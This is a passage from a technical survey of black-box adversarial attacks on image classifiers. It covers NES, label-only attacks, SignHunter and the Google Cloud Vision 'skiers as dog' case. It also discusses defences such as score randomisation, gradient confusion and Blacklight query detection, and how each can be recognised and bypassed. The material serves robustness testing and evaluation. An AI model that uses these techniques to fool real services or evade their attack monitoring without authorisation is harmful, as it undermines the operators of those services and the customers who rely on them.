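4. Query the candidate $\hat x = \Pi_{\epsilon'}\big(x_t + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\hat g)\big)$.
5. If the target class is on the list, accept both the candidate and the new limit: $x_{t+1} = \hat x$ and $\epsilon = \epsilon'$.
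6. If it is not, halve $\eta$ and return to step 4. Once $\eta$ falls below a minimum $\eta_{\min}$, halve $\delta$ and return to step 3. If the limit has already reached $\epsilon_{\text{end}}$, return to step 2 for a new estimate instead.
7. Stop if $\epsilon = \epsilon_{\text{end}}$ and the target class ranks first, or if the budget has run out. Otherwise return to step 2.

Step 6 deals with two possible causes of failure. If the gradient step was too long, a shorter one helps. If even a very short step fails, the reduction must have been too large, because the candidate is then little more than the current image clipped to the tighter limit. With a small enough $\delta$, the candidate is almost identical to the current image, for which the target class is on the list. The attack can therefore always keep the target class on the list, but it may stop making progress.

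The reductions have to be small because the gradient estimates are poor. A sign step based on 50 random directions raises the loss by about 1.4% as much as one with perfect signs, so a step of 0.05 gains about as much as a perfect step of 0.0007. In the worst case, tightening the limit by 0.001 costs as much as a perfect step of 0.001 gains. The real cost is usually lower, since moving towards the original photograph is not the worst possible direction for the target's score. But a reduction of 0.01 could easily remove more than one gradient step restores. (These figures are calculations under the earlier bell-curve assumption.)

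Huawei's *Source code for mindarmour.attacks.black.natural_evolutionary_strategy* (2019), a reimplementation of the attack, halves the step size and then the reduction in the same way. To keep a reserve of confidence, it tightens the limit only when the average of $-\log p_{y^*}$ over the perturbed images is below a threshold, by default 0.25, which corresponds to a target probability of about 78%. After a successful reduction, the next one it tries is at least 0.1. In the printed algorithm, $\delta$ can only fall, so three halvings early in the attack make all the remaining reductions eight times smaller.

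The target class can also drop out of the top k for a perturbed image during the gradient estimate in step 2. Huawei's code then sets the target's probability to zero and takes its logarithm, and the resulting infinite loss ruins the whole estimate. The lowest returned probability is a safer substitute, because the target's hidden probability can't be higher than that. If the target drops out for many of the perturbed images, it is too close to the bottom of the list, and the attack should raise its probability before tightening the limit again.

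### When only the top class is visible

With k = 1, the attacker sees the target's score only when the target ranks first. Every image the attack accepts must therefore already be classified as the target, though it may still be too far from the original. The attack searches the region that the classifier assigns to the target class for an image close enough to the original, and it ends when the distance limit reaches $\epsilon_{\text{end}}$.

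With a larger k, the target may drop lower on the list during the attack and recover later. The attacker can also use the margin loss, because any list of at least two classes that includes the target also includes its strongest competitor. With k = 1, the attacker learns only the name and score of the class that replaced the target when a candidate fails.

The minimum number of queries can be calculated from the published settings. Tightening the limit from 0.5 to 0.05 in steps of 0.001 takes 450 steps. At 50 queries per gradient estimate, that is 22,500 queries, plus at least 450 to check the candidates and more if the attack has to back off. An attacker with 10,000 queries could take about 196 steps and would still be at a limit of about 0.30. An attack with these settings and that budget would therefore fail on every classifier, including one with no resistance.

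Ilyas and colleagues tested the attack with k = 1 on the same network and with the same final limit as in the full-score test, again using 1,000 photographs and random targets. It succeeded on 93.6% of the photographs, with a median of 49,624 queries. That is a little over twice the floor, so the typical attack probably backed off often or needed many gradient steps that did not tighten the limit. That many queries would have cost about \$113 at Clarifai's 2018 price.

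The 2017 version of the paper had tested an attacker who saw the top ten classes. Both versions also ran the attack with full scores:

| Version | Classes visible | Success | Queries, restricted | Queries, full scores | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 10 | 95.5% | 104,342 (mean) | 24,780 (mean) | 4.2 |
| 2018 | 1 | 93.6% | 49,624 (median) | 11,550 (median) | 4.3 |

The table is weak evidence that seeing ten classes is hardly better than seeing one, because the two versions may have used different settings, and a ratio of means depends much more on the slowest attacks than a ratio of medians does. A fair comparison would run the same code with both values of k. The table does suggest that much of the increase in queries comes from starting at an image of the target class, since both attackers had to do this.

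The attacker also needs a suitable starting image. In 2017, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues took one from the test set for each pair of photograph and target class. Their released code, *limited blackbox attacks*, has a separate script that prepares these images before the attack. Against a real service, the attacker has to use queries to find out which pictures the service assigns to the target class, and a tester should count those queries too.

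### Skiers labelled as a dog

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the attack on Google Cloud Vision, which had several thousand classes but no public list, and returned up to ten labels per image. They took a photograph of skiers that the service had labelled "skiing" and "ski", and chose "dog" as the target because it was not among the original labels. They started from a photograph of a dog and gradually changed it to resemble the skiers, with a final limit of 0.1, or about 25 grey levels, twice the limit in their ImageNet tests.

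The final image looked like the skiers, but the service ranked "dog" first with a score of 91%. It gave "dog like mammal" 87%, "snow" 84%, "arctic" 70% and five other labels between 67% and 50%, for a total of 634% across the nine labels.

The attack had added a dog to the labels and removed those for skiing, but six of the nine labels still described a cold or snowy scene. A search for snow would therefore have found the photograph, although a search for skiing would have missed it. When a service assigns many labels at once, ranking the target first is only one possible definition of success, and a tester should choose the definition that matches how the labels are used.

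The demonstration shows that the method can work on a commercial system whose class list is unknown and whose scores are not probabilities. The research group LabSix's own announcement, *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017), offered both images for download so that anyone could submit them to the public demonstration page. But the demonstration used only one photograph and one target, so it gives no success rate for the service, and "dog" may be easier to reach than a label the service rarely assigns.

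### What a service returns today

The format had changed little by January 2026, when Google Cloud's documentation for label detection gave ten results as the default, each with a confidence score from 0 to 1. Customers can request a different number through the maxResults setting. Each label also has a "topicality" value, which measures the label's relevance to the whole image.

The attacker may therefore have some control over k. A tester should request the longest list the service will return before building an attack around ten labels. If the target class appears further down the list with a usable score, the attack can start from the original photograph instead of an image of the target class. Suya and colleagues note that Clarifai's models returned scores for at most 200 classes, which would leave out most of a vocabulary of thousands but include many plausible targets.

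Other systems return no scores. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* that some medical and commercial systems hide them because of data-privacy rules and the limited resources of mobile devices.

### When the scores disappear as well

Ilyas and colleagues extended their attack to services that return only a ranked list of labels. They needed a number that changes gradually as the image changes, so they used the image's robustness to noise. They explain that the more firmly an image belongs to the target class, the more of its noisy copies the classifier will also assign to that class.

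The attacker first gives each list a whole-number value that depends on the target's position:

$$R(x) = k + 1 - \mathrm{rank}(y^* \mid x)$$

with $R(x) = 0$ if the target is missing. (The paper prints $k - \mathrm{rank}$, which for k = 1 gives zero for a target in first place and leaves open what a missing target gets.) The substitute score is the average of this value over $m$ slightly noisy copies:

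$$\hat S(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} R(x + \mu\,\delta_j)$$

Each $\delta_j$ holds an independent random number between −1 and 1 for every pixel value. With k = 1, $\hat S$ is the share of noisy copies that the classifier assigns to the target, so 40 out of 50 copies gives a score of 0.8. The attack then proceeds as before, with $\hat S$ in place of the probability.

Without a visible score, the attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries. That is about 54 times the median for k = 1 with a visible score. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 noisy copies to estimate each score, so needing 50 queries instead of one could account for nearly all of the increase.

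The substitute score is also imprecise. With 50 copies and a true share of 0.8, its standard error is about 0.06, which carries over into every finite difference. The score is also informative only when the image is very close to the boundary of the target's region. At the published noise radius of $\mu = 0.001$, the noise on an Inception v3 input has an $\ell_2$ length of about 0.3, but most of it points in directions that do not affect the target's score. By calculation, it typically moves the image only about 0.0006 towards or away from a locally flat boundary. An image further inside the region keeps its label in all 50 copies, so the estimated gradient is zero. The shrinking limit helps by repeatedly pushing the image back towards the boundary.

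Rounding would remove most noise this small from an ordinary image file, so a tester would need a larger radius. Anyone using Huawei's 2019 code should also check its label-only mode, which averages the score over all the perturbed images before multiplying it by the noise patterns. Each pattern is paired with its opposite, so the products cancel and the gradient estimate is zero apart from rounding error.

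Later label-only attacks mostly measure something else: the distance to the boundary. For a direction $v$ from the original image, Liu and colleagues write this as

$$g(v) = \min\{r > 0 : C(x + r v) \neq y\}$$

where $C$ gives the predicted label and $y$ is the true class. For a targeted attack, the condition becomes $C(x + rv) = y^*$. The attacker looks for the direction with the smallest $g$.

This distance changes gradually with the direction, although each query returns only a label. A binary search over an interval of length 1 locates a boundary crossing to within 0.001 in ten queries, whereas one noisy score takes 50. Often the attacker doesn't need the search. To check whether a new direction reaches the boundary sooner than the current one, the attacker can query a point along it slightly inside the current distance and see whether the label is already wrong. SignOpt, one of the attacks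 that Liu and colleagues describe, builds a gradient estimate from such comparisons, typically with 200 directions. If each takes one query, the estimate takes about 200 queries, while 50 perturbed images with 50 noisy copies each take 2,500.

Other attacks do not estimate the gradient. RayS flips the signs of ever smaller blocks of pixel values, as SignHunter does, and keeps a flip if it brings the boundary closer. ADBA compares two such flips at a time, which avoids a full binary search for each. Liu and colleagues add a starting direction based on the frequencies in the original image, which requires no queries, and try to keep coherent regions together during the search. They report higher success rates than earlier label-only attacks, particularly with small query budgets, in tests that include commercial services.

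### Top-k attacks against label-only attacks

An attacker who can see the top-k scores can ignore them and run a label-only attack, so an attack designed for top-k scores should do at least as well as the best label-only one. Suya and colleagues tested this using targeted attacks with a limit of 100,000 queries, where the attacker saw only the top class and its score.

Suya and colleagues compared the NES attack with their own adaptation of Square Attack and with SignFlip, a label-only attack. Like the NES attack, the adapted Square Attack starts from a random image of the target class and moves towards the original. They first kept the NES rule that the perturbation limit may shrink only when the loss passes a fixed threshold, but this worked badly. They replaced the fixed threshold with one that starts at 1 and halves whenever ten iterations in a row fail to find a useful smaller perturbation.

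The adapted Square Attack clearly outperformed NES as the number of queries grew, and reached a success rate of just over 30%. SignFlip still did better at most query counts. Like the other two attacks when k = 1, SignFlip keeps the target class ranked first, but it never uses the score.

The NES result is hard to reconcile with the 2018 figures. A median of 49,624 queries and a success rate of 93.6% imply that roughly half of the attacks succeeded within 50,000 queries. If Square Attack's 30% is its success rate at the full 100,000 queries, then NES succeeded less than 30% of the time in this experiment, even with twice as many queries. Different target networks, starting images or settings could explain the gap, since the attack depends on all of them. The experiment is therefore better evidence that existing top-k attacks are underdeveloped than that NES can't do much better.

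Suya and colleagues interpret this similarly. They argue that the extra score should intuitively help, but that researchers have put far more work into label-only attacks. They also tried to get better results by combining approaches, and found that this was not straightforward. The score could plausibly help a label-only attack by showing how far inside the target's region an image lies, which would save some of the queries needed to locate the boundary. But near the boundary, where these attacks mostly operate, the label already gives the attacker much of the same information.

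A low success rate for the 2018 algorithm alone is weak evidence of robustness, so testers should also run a strong label-only attack alongside any top-k attack and judge the service by whichever attack does better.

Hiding scores makes targeted attacks harder. Suya and colleagues report that, at 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks with full scores succeeded almost every time. Most of that protection seems to come from hiding the scores of the lower-ranked classes. If the best targeted attack on a service that returns only the top score ignores that score, hiding it too would do little to stop targeted attacks, although it would remove the signal that untargeted attacks rely on.

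## When the returned scores are randomised or reshaped

A service can return all its scores with altered values instead of hiding them. Many customers use only the label, so they notice no change as long as the highest-scoring class stays the same. Gradient estimation is far more sensitive, because a finite difference divides the difference between two nearly equal losses by a small step.

### How noise enters the estimate

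Suppose the service adds random noise to every score, drawn afresh for each query, with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. The attacker uses one score as the loss and queries $x + hv$ and $x - hv$. With $e_+$ and $e_-$ for the noise in the two answers, the central difference becomes

$$\frac{L(x + hv) - L(x - hv)}{2h} + \frac{e_+ - e_-}{2h}$$

The first term is the ordinary estimate and the second is the error. The two noise values are independent, so their variances add up to $2s^2$ and their difference has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,s$. Dividing by $2h$ gives the standard deviation of the error:

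$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,s}{2h} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2}\,h}$$

Halving the step doubles this error. If the loss is the logarithm of a score $p$, the noise in the loss is roughly $s/p$, so classes with low scores give the least reliable slopes.

For example, suppose a classifier gives the top class 0.90 and the runner-up 0.05, and the service adds noise with $s = 0.01$. The noise will not change the label in practice, because it would have to close a gap of 0.85, which is 60 times the standard deviation of the difference between two noisy scores. Suppose an NES attacker then queries two images, one step of $h = 0.001$ either way along a direction in which the top score has a slope of 0.5. Their true scores differ by 0.001, but the noise in that difference is typically 0.014. The estimated slope is therefore 0.5 plus or minus 7.1, and it has the right sign only 53% of the time.

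To reduce the error to 0.5, the attacker would have to average 200 answers at each of the two images. One gradient estimate from 50 directions would then take 20,000 queries instead of 100.

Noise also lowers the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true gradient $g$. It multiplies the squared cosine by

$$\frac{\|g\|_2^2}{\|g\|_2^2 + s^2/2h^2}$$

If the gradient in the example has length 0.5, the cosine for 50 directions on Inception v3 falls from 0.014 to about 0.001. Averaging 200 answers per image raises it to 0.010, while spending the same 20,000 queries on 10,000 different directions would restore it to 0.014. Testing a defence only against an attacker who repeats identical queries can therefore overstate its strength.

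### Adding noise to the scores

In *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019) proposed adding independent normal noise to each class probability as a defence. They believed they were the first to randomise a model's output directly.

The cost is an occasional wrong label. If the top class leads another by $\delta$, the noise reverses their order with probability $\Phi(-\delta/\sqrt{2}s)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. (The printed formula divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation, which makes reversals look much rarer than they are.)

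The table gives the success rate of NES on 100 ImageNet images at four noise levels. The last column is calculated from the corrected formula.

| Noise variance | Standard deviation | NES success | Chance that a class leading by 0.2 falls behind a given rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 73% | practically 0% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 2% | 8% |
| 0.0576 | 0.24 | 1% | 28% |

Khan and colleagues report that noise with a variance of 0.0001 leaves accuracy unchanged, but NES still succeeded on 73% of the images at that level. The stronger noise that nearly stopped NES can change the labels of images classified with low confidence.

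ZOO was much easier to stop, and a variance of 0.000001 was enough. Its step is ten times smaller than NES's, and it moves one pixel value at a time, so it has to detect much smaller changes in the scores.

Khan and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the noise, runs ZOO for twice as many iterations and averages 10, 50 or 100 answers per image. This attacker succeeded no more often. By the formula, averaging 100 answers reduces the error only tenfold, which is too little at ZOO's step size. The test doesn't rule out that taking larger steps or measuring more directions would work. A white-box attacker overcame the noise by averaging a few samples, probably because an exact gradient calculation doesn't divide the noise by a small step.

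Output noise performed worse as a defence in later tests. *Random Logit Scaling* tested a version that adds noise to the logits of a ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier. NES still succeeded on 78% of images and Bandits on 82%, and the noise lowered the classifier's accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

### Multiplying the logits by a random number

*Random Logit Scaling* proposes a defence of the same name, or RLS, that never changes the label. For each query, the service draws a random positive number $m$ and multiplies every logit by it before applying the softmax. The ratio between any two scores becomes

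$$\frac{p_i'}{p_j'} = \left(\frac{p_i}{p_j}\right)^m$$

A ratio above 1 stays above 1, so the classes keep their order and accuracy doesn't change. The scores vary widely with $m$. If a two-class model gives 0.9 and 0.1, the service returns 0.75 for the top class when $m = 0.5$, 0.988 when $m = 2$ and 0.99998 when $m = 5$.

Scaling the logits by $m$ multiplies the log margin by $m$. In the two-class example, where the true margin is 2.2, drawing $m$ uniformly from 0.5 to 10 gives the returned margin a standard deviation of about 6. With the NES step of 0.001, this causes an error of about 4,300 in the estimated slope. The noise is proportional to the margin, so it shrinks as the two classes approach a tie.

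The main tests used 1,000 images from each dataset, with at most 10,000 queries per image and an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation limit of 0.05. The table shows attack success rates.

| Classifier | Attack | No defence | Logit noise | RLS, 0.5 to 10 | RLS, 0.5 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | NES | 99.3% | 78.4% | 57.8% | 56.9% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Bandits | 99.6% | 82.3% | 54.2% | 27.5% |
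| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | NES | 99.5% | 87.4% | 79.4% | 73.0% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Bandits | 100% | 51.1% | 25.7% | 1.6% |

The wider range hurts Bandits far more than NES, probably because a few wildly wrong measurements can dominate Bandits' running record for hundreds of rounds, whereas in NES they affect only one step's estimate. With the wider range, successful Bandits attacks on ResNet-50 averaged only 21 queries, which suggests that they succeeded only on images already close to a class boundary.

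RLS makes a model's confidence scores less trustworthy. Expected calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. On ResNet-18, RLS raised this error from 0.027 to 0.040 with the narrower range and to 0.045 with the wider one. This matters to customers, such as hospitals, who act on the score as well as the label.

The paper's adaptive attacker knows about RLS and averages $k$ answers per image. Against ResNet-18, this attacker succeeded on 36% to 40% of images at $k = 1$ and on 72% to 74% at $k = 100$, depending on the range. Without a defence, the same attack succeeded on every image in the main test, so RLS still protected roughly a quarter of the images at $k = 100$.

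However, the adaptive tests used only Square Attack, which doesn't estimate a gradient. It compares images that are much further apart than the two images in a finite difference, so it needs less precise scores. In the two-class example, averaging 100 repeated queries would reduce the NES error only from about 4,300 to 430. Averaging alone might therefore help a gradient estimator less than it helps Square Attack, but nobody has shown how an NES or Bandits attack adapted to RLS would perform. The paper offers no formal guarantee and states that an attacker with enough repeated queries could remove the effect of the randomness.

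### Altering the scores to misdirect the estimate

Averaging reduces random errors, but it can't remove an error that is the same every time. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) uses this fact in a defence without randomness. An untargeted attacker tries to lower $f$, the top score minus the second-highest score. The service returns altered scores that give the attacker a different function, $\tilde f$, whose gradient should point away from that of $f$.

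For each query, the defence goes through four steps:

1. Run the network and compute how each logit changes with each pixel value.
2. Use these derivatives to work out which slopes would mislead the attacker most.
3. Search for scores that come closest to producing those slopes, with a total change of at most 0.5 across all classes.
4. Rescale the scores to add up to 1, and restore the original top class if it has lost first place.

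This adds about 15% to the running time. On ImageNet, the defence optimises only 20 of the 1,000 scores to save computation.

Javeri and colleagues tested four attacks, but only Bandits estimates gradients. They didn't test ZOO or NES, and they allowed only 1,000 queries per image. The table gives Bandits' success rates under $\ell_\infty$.

| Classifier | No defence | Logit noise | RLS, 0.5 to 10 | Gradient confusion |
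|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 98.0% | 47.7% | 25.1% | 28.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 87.1% | 76.0% | 47.8% | 35.7% |

Under $\ell_2$, gradient confusion reduced Bandits' success on the CIFAR-10 classifier from 82.7% to 0.9%. Accuracy didn't fall, but the scores changed more than under any other defence in the comparison. The total change on ImageNet averaged 0.58, compared with 0.33 for RLS and 0.26 for logit noise. This average also exceeds the intended limit of 0.5, probably because the last step changes the scores again after the search. Javeri and colleagues don't report the calibration error, so the harm to customers who rely on confidence figures is unknown.

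It is also unclear why the defence works. Javeri and colleagues measured the angle between the true gradient and the direction the attacker would follow, using ten images from each dataset. On CIFAR-10 the angle averaged 25 to 28 degrees. On ImageNet the averages for individual images ranged from 24.5 to 84.4 degrees, with many near 50. All are below 90 degrees, so the attacker's direction still leads towards misclassification.

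An angle of 28 degrees has a cosine of 0.88, which by the earlier arithmetic should slow a gradient-estimation attack by about an eighth. That can't explain a fall from 98% to 28%. Even an angle of 50 degrees would only reduce the cosine of a typical NES estimate on Inception v3 from 0.014 to 0.009. The angles come from runs of Square Attack, so they may have been larger during the Bandits attacks. Another possible cause is that the alteration changes from one query to the next. The defence's derivation ignores this change, but a finite difference would include it and divide it by the small step. Javeri and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't establish the cause.

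### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Javeri and colleagues support the defence with a theorem about gradient-estimation attacks. It describes a service that answers each query with the true function $f$ with probability $p$, and with the altered function $\tilde f$ otherwise. After $T$ steps, and leaving out the slight smoothing of both functions, the result is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbb{E}\|\nabla f(x_t)\|^2 \;\leq\; \frac{C(p)}{p\sqrt{T}} \;-\; \frac{1-p}{p}\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbb{E}\langle \nabla f(x_t), \nabla \tilde f(x_t)\rangle$$

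where $C(p)$ depends on the size of the input, the perturbation limit and how steep the two functions are. The left side is the average squared length of the true gradient during the attack. In this analysis, an attack has converged when that average is small. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their inner product is negative and the right side grows. Javeri and colleagues conclude that the attacker needs more queries.

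The conclusion doesn't follow, because the right side is an upper bound on how badly the attack can perform. Raising it removes a guarantee of fast convergence, but the attack may converge just as fast as before. Proving that the attacker needs more queries would take a lower bound, which the theorem doesn't provide.

The theorem is weaker still when $p = 0$, the value Javeri and colleagues choose for the defence, because every answer then comes from $\tilde f$. The bound above divides by zero. In the theorem's original form, the term containing the true gradient's length is multiplied by $p$ and disappears, leaving only a statement about the average inner product.

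The theorem also assumes that the true and altered functions differ very little at every image, but the measured changes to the scores are large. And the attack ends as soon as the label changes, whether or not the gradient has become small.

Javeri and colleagues tried two adapted versions of Square Attack against a vision transformer, a different type of ImageNet network. The version that averages ten answers had a success rate of 24.0%, and the version that reverses direction after repeated failures had 30.1%. Ordinary Square Attack had reached 33.8% under $\ell_\infty$. The paper doesn't specify which limit the adapted attacks used, but unless it was the harder $\ell_2$ limit, they did worse than the attack they were meant to improve. A deterministic service returns identical answers, so averaging them only wastes queries. How well the defence protects against an attacker who exploits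 knowledge of it is therefore still unmeasured.

Such knowledge can matter a lot against AAA-sine, an older defence that also reshapes the scores without randomness. AAA-sine limited Square Attack to a 45.8% success rate on CIFAR-10. *Random Logit Scaling* found that the direction-reversing attack it designed for AAA-sine raised the rate to 81.4%.

### Blocked estimates and real robustness

None of these defences changes the network's weights. RLS and gradient confusion also return the same label as the unprotected network for every image, so any image that fools the unprotected network also fools the protected service. These two defences only make such images harder to find using scores. Output noise may change a label at random, but it doesn't make the right label more likely.

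*Random Logit Scaling* nevertheless claims "genuine robustness" because attack success rose by only about two percentage points when the budget grew from 5,000 to 10,000 queries. One would also expect this plateau if the attack were receiving useless measurements, since more queries don't help an attacker who keeps using them in the same way.

A white-box test can distinguish the two explanations. The owner runs PGD on the network using its unaltered scores, then sends each resulting image once to the protected service. If NES failed on the service but these images get wrong labels, the defence was blocking the gradient estimate and the network is still vulnerable.

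An outside tester can instead run a transfer test, preparing adversarial images on a surrogate model and sending each one to the target once. This attack doesn't use the returned scores, so altering them can't stop it. Success proves that the target is still vulnerable, but the attack may also fail simply because the surrogate is a poor match. A label-only attack is another check, and *Random Logit Scaling* itself says that RLS has limited effect against one.

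Khan and colleagues say that their defence doesn't address transfer attacks and that preventing them will require changes to how models are trained. Javeri and colleagues report neither a white-box nor a transfer test. For all three defences, it would be fair to claim that certain score-based attacks succeed less often within a stated number of queries, but this doesn't show how accurate the network is on adversarial images from another source.

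### Services that look for near-identical queries

A service can also return its scores unchanged and monitor incoming images for signs of an attack. An attack that estimates gradients has to submit many nearly identical images, which ordinary customers rarely do. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, found that consecutive attack queries were 20 to 380 times closer together than randomly paired ImageNet photographs.

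Comparing every new image with millions of stored ones would take too long, so Blacklight compares short fingerprints. It first rounds the pixel values, which removes small differences. Then it converts overlapping stretches of the image into hashes, which are numbers that change completely if anything in the stretch changes. It keeps 50 of these hashes as the fingerprint, and a secret value in the calculation prevents outsiders from predicting them. If a new fingerprint shares more than a set number of hashes with a stored one, Blacklight flags the query. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also flags more queries from innocent customers.

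Li and colleagues tested five attacks on four image datasets, including NES with full scores and with labels only. Blacklight detected four of the five after two to six queries, and the fifth after fewer than 40 on average. It flagged more than 90% of the queries in those four attacks. Flagging most queries matters because an attacker who loses one account can open another and continue. When the service rejected every flagged query, no persistent attacker succeeded. However, Li and colleagues report a detection rate of only 81% for one type of simulated, highly efficient attack.

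Blacklight doesn't make the classifier more robust either. In an authorised test, the owner should therefore measure the network with detection off and the whole service with detection on, and report the two results separately.

### Recognising each condition

An attacker can detect most of these defences by sending the same image more than once, as in the earlier check, and by repeating a whole gradient estimate at that image.

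| Condition | Same image sent again | Same estimate repeated | During the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on the scores | slightly different scores, sometimes a different label | estimates disagree | loss wanders up and down |
| Random logit scaling | very different scores, same order of classes | estimates disagree, less so near a class boundary | loss jumps, most strongly when the margin is large |
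| Gradient confusion | identical scores | estimates agree | loss doesn't fall as the estimate predicts |
| Query-similarity detection | refusals or a blocked account | the service may refuse before the estimate is complete | refusals continue |
| Robust network, unaltered scores | identical scores | estimates agree | loss levels off before the label changes |

The repeated estimate must use the same random directions as the first, because two NES estimates from different sets of 50 directions are almost perpendicular on a large image even when the service adds no noise. With the same directions, the cosine between the two estimates is 1 for a deterministic service and would be close to zero with the noise in the first worked example.

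Identical scores from repeated queries don't rule out noise, because the service could store its answers or tie the noise to the image. The tester can change one pixel value by one grey level and query again. If the scores move far more than they do for other changes of that size, the service is probably altering them.

Gradient confusion passes both repeat tests, and a loss that does not fall can also come from a robust network or a badly chosen step. The model's owner can switch the defence off, repeat the estimate with the same directions and compute the cosine between the two results. A tester without that access must rely on adversarial images transferred from another model and on a label-only attack. If either changes the label on images where gradient estimation failed, the tester should not count those images as robust.

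## Comparing attacks and reading their reported numbers

A paper on a new attack usually reports a failure rate and an average number of queries. The average normally covers only successful attacks, so an attack that fails on every hard image can have a lower average than one that succeeds on them.

### Averages that leave out the failures

Ilyas and colleagues tested $\ell_\infty$ attacks on Inception v3. NES averaged slightly fewer queries per success than Bandits with only the time prior, but it failed on 22.2% of the images, compared with 11.6% for Bandits. Every failure used the full 10,000 queries.

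Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly include the failures with a simple formula. If an attack fails on a share $f$ of the images, averages $a$ queries on the rest and has a budget of $Q$, its average over all images is

$$(1 - f)\,a + f\,Q$$

For NES this is 0.778 × 1,735 + 0.222 × 10,000, or about 3,570. Dividing the result by the success rate gives the number of queries per adversarial image found, which is what an attacker who pays for queries would care about.

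| Attack | Average over successes | Average over all images | Queries per adversarial image |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 1,735 | 3,570 | 4,588 |
| Bandits, time prior only | 1,781 | 2,734 | 3,093 |
| Bandits, both priors | 1,117 | 1,526 | 1,599 |

The correction can also shrink an advantage. On VGG16 under $\ell_2$, Bandits averaged 594 queries over its successes, less than half of NES's 1,244. But Bandits failed more often, and the averages over all images are almost equal, at 2,212 for Bandits and 2,260 for NES.

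Counting each failure as using the full query budget sometimes reverses the ranking of two attacks. *Square Attack* compares its method with SimBA, which adds small patterns to the image one at a time and keeps those that help. On Inception v3 under $\ell_2$, SimBA averaged 651 queries per success and Square Attack 1,100, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of the images and Square Attack on 7.1%. With failures counted at the full budget, the averages are 3,970 for SimBA and 1,732 for Square Attack.

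Another solution is to compare attacks only on images that all of them solved. On those images, Square Attack's average query count fell from 1,100 to 352, while SimBA's was 647. This compares speed fairly on easy images, but it leaves out the images on which the attacks differ most, and adding one weak attack to the comparison can exclude many more images.

The failure-adjusted average also has a weakness, because it depends on the query budget. It counts every failure as 10,000 queries, whether the attack would have succeeded on the next query or not at all. Two such averages are comparable only if both tests used the same budget.

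### Success at every budget

A curve avoids having to choose one number. For each number of queries $q$, let $S(q)$ be the share of images that the attack has fooled within $q$ queries. The height of the curve at the budget gives the success rate, and the point where it crosses 50% gives the median over all images. The failure-adjusted average is the area above the curve:

$$\sum_{q=0}^{Q-1} \big(1 - S(q)\big)$$

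Each image adds 1 to this sum for every query it survives, up to $Q$. A reader can therefore recover all the usual summaries from the curve, and also read off the success rate at a budget the paper doesn't report. If two curves cross, as they did for the covariance attack of Sahu and colleagues and its closest rival, neither attack is better at every budget.

The Bandits and SignHunter papers both include such curves, although people mostly quote the averages. A curve should start at zero, but it does so only if the tester leaves out images the classifier already gets wrong. In one ImageNet sample used by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, counting those images as successes would have started the curve at 21%.

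### SignHunter: finding only the signs

SignHunter, an attack by Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly, changes every pixel value by the full limit $\epsilon$ in each query. It flips the signs of these changes in ever smaller blocks and undoes any flip that lowers the loss.

If the loss is linear and $s_i$ is the current sign for pixel value $i$, the loss rises by $\epsilon\sum_i s_i g_i$. Flipping a block $B$ changes this by

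$$-2\epsilon\sum_{i \in B} s_i g_i$$

which doesn't depend on the signs outside the block. The flip helps if the wrong signs in the block outweigh the right ones, with each value weighted by the size of its gradient entry.

For the earlier four-pixel gradient, (2, 1, −1, −1), starting with all four signs positive gives a sum $\sum_i s_i g_i$ of 1. Flipping everything gives −1 and flipping the first half gives −5, so SignHunter undoes both. Flipping the second half gives 5, the maximum, so the attack has found all four signs with four queries. If the gradient were (2, −1, 1, −1), each half would contain a positive and a negative entry, and finding the signs would take seven queries.

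If the loss is close to linear, SignHunter has found all the signs of the gradient once it has tested every value separately. It then does at least as well as the fast gradient sign method with the true gradient. Testing every value separately takes more than half a million queries for Inception v3. With 10,000 queries, SignHunter can only finish testing blocks of about 65 values. Its successful attacks on ImageNet under $\ell_\infty$ took 579 queries on average, enough to finish testing blocks of about 1,000 values. If the program stores the image row by row, such a block is slightly more than one row of pixels.

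Besides measuring a slope, any SignHunter query may itself fool the classifier, because each one uses the whole perturbation limit. An NES probe lies so close to the current image that it rarely fools the classifier unless that image is already near a decision boundary.

### SignHunter against NES and Bandits

Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 images from each of three datasets, with a budget of 10,000 queries per image. The table gives the failure rate and the average number of queries over all images, calculated from their results. Because they round failure rates to whole percentages, the averages may be off by about 50 queries.

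| Test | NES | Bandits | SignHunter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ | 63%, 6,387 | 68%, 6,905 | 0%, 11 |
| MNIST, $\ell_2$ | 63%, 6,434 | 59%, 6,176 | 4%, 1,422 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ | 37%, 3,897 | 95%, 9,522 | 7%, 813 |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ | 67%, 6,864 | 39%, 4,633 | 21%, 2,647 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 26%, 3,737 | 7%, 1,639 | 2%, 767 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_2$ | 42%, 5,008 | 11%, 2,556 | 23%, 3,829 |

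The SignHunter paper's headline claim is that its attack fails 3.8 times less often than the earlier attacks "combined". That figure matches a comparison with the best rival in each of the six tests. Most of the advantage comes from MNIST and CIFAR-10. SignHunter did worse in the two ImageNet tests, where its failure rates add up to 25 percentage points and the best rival's to 18.

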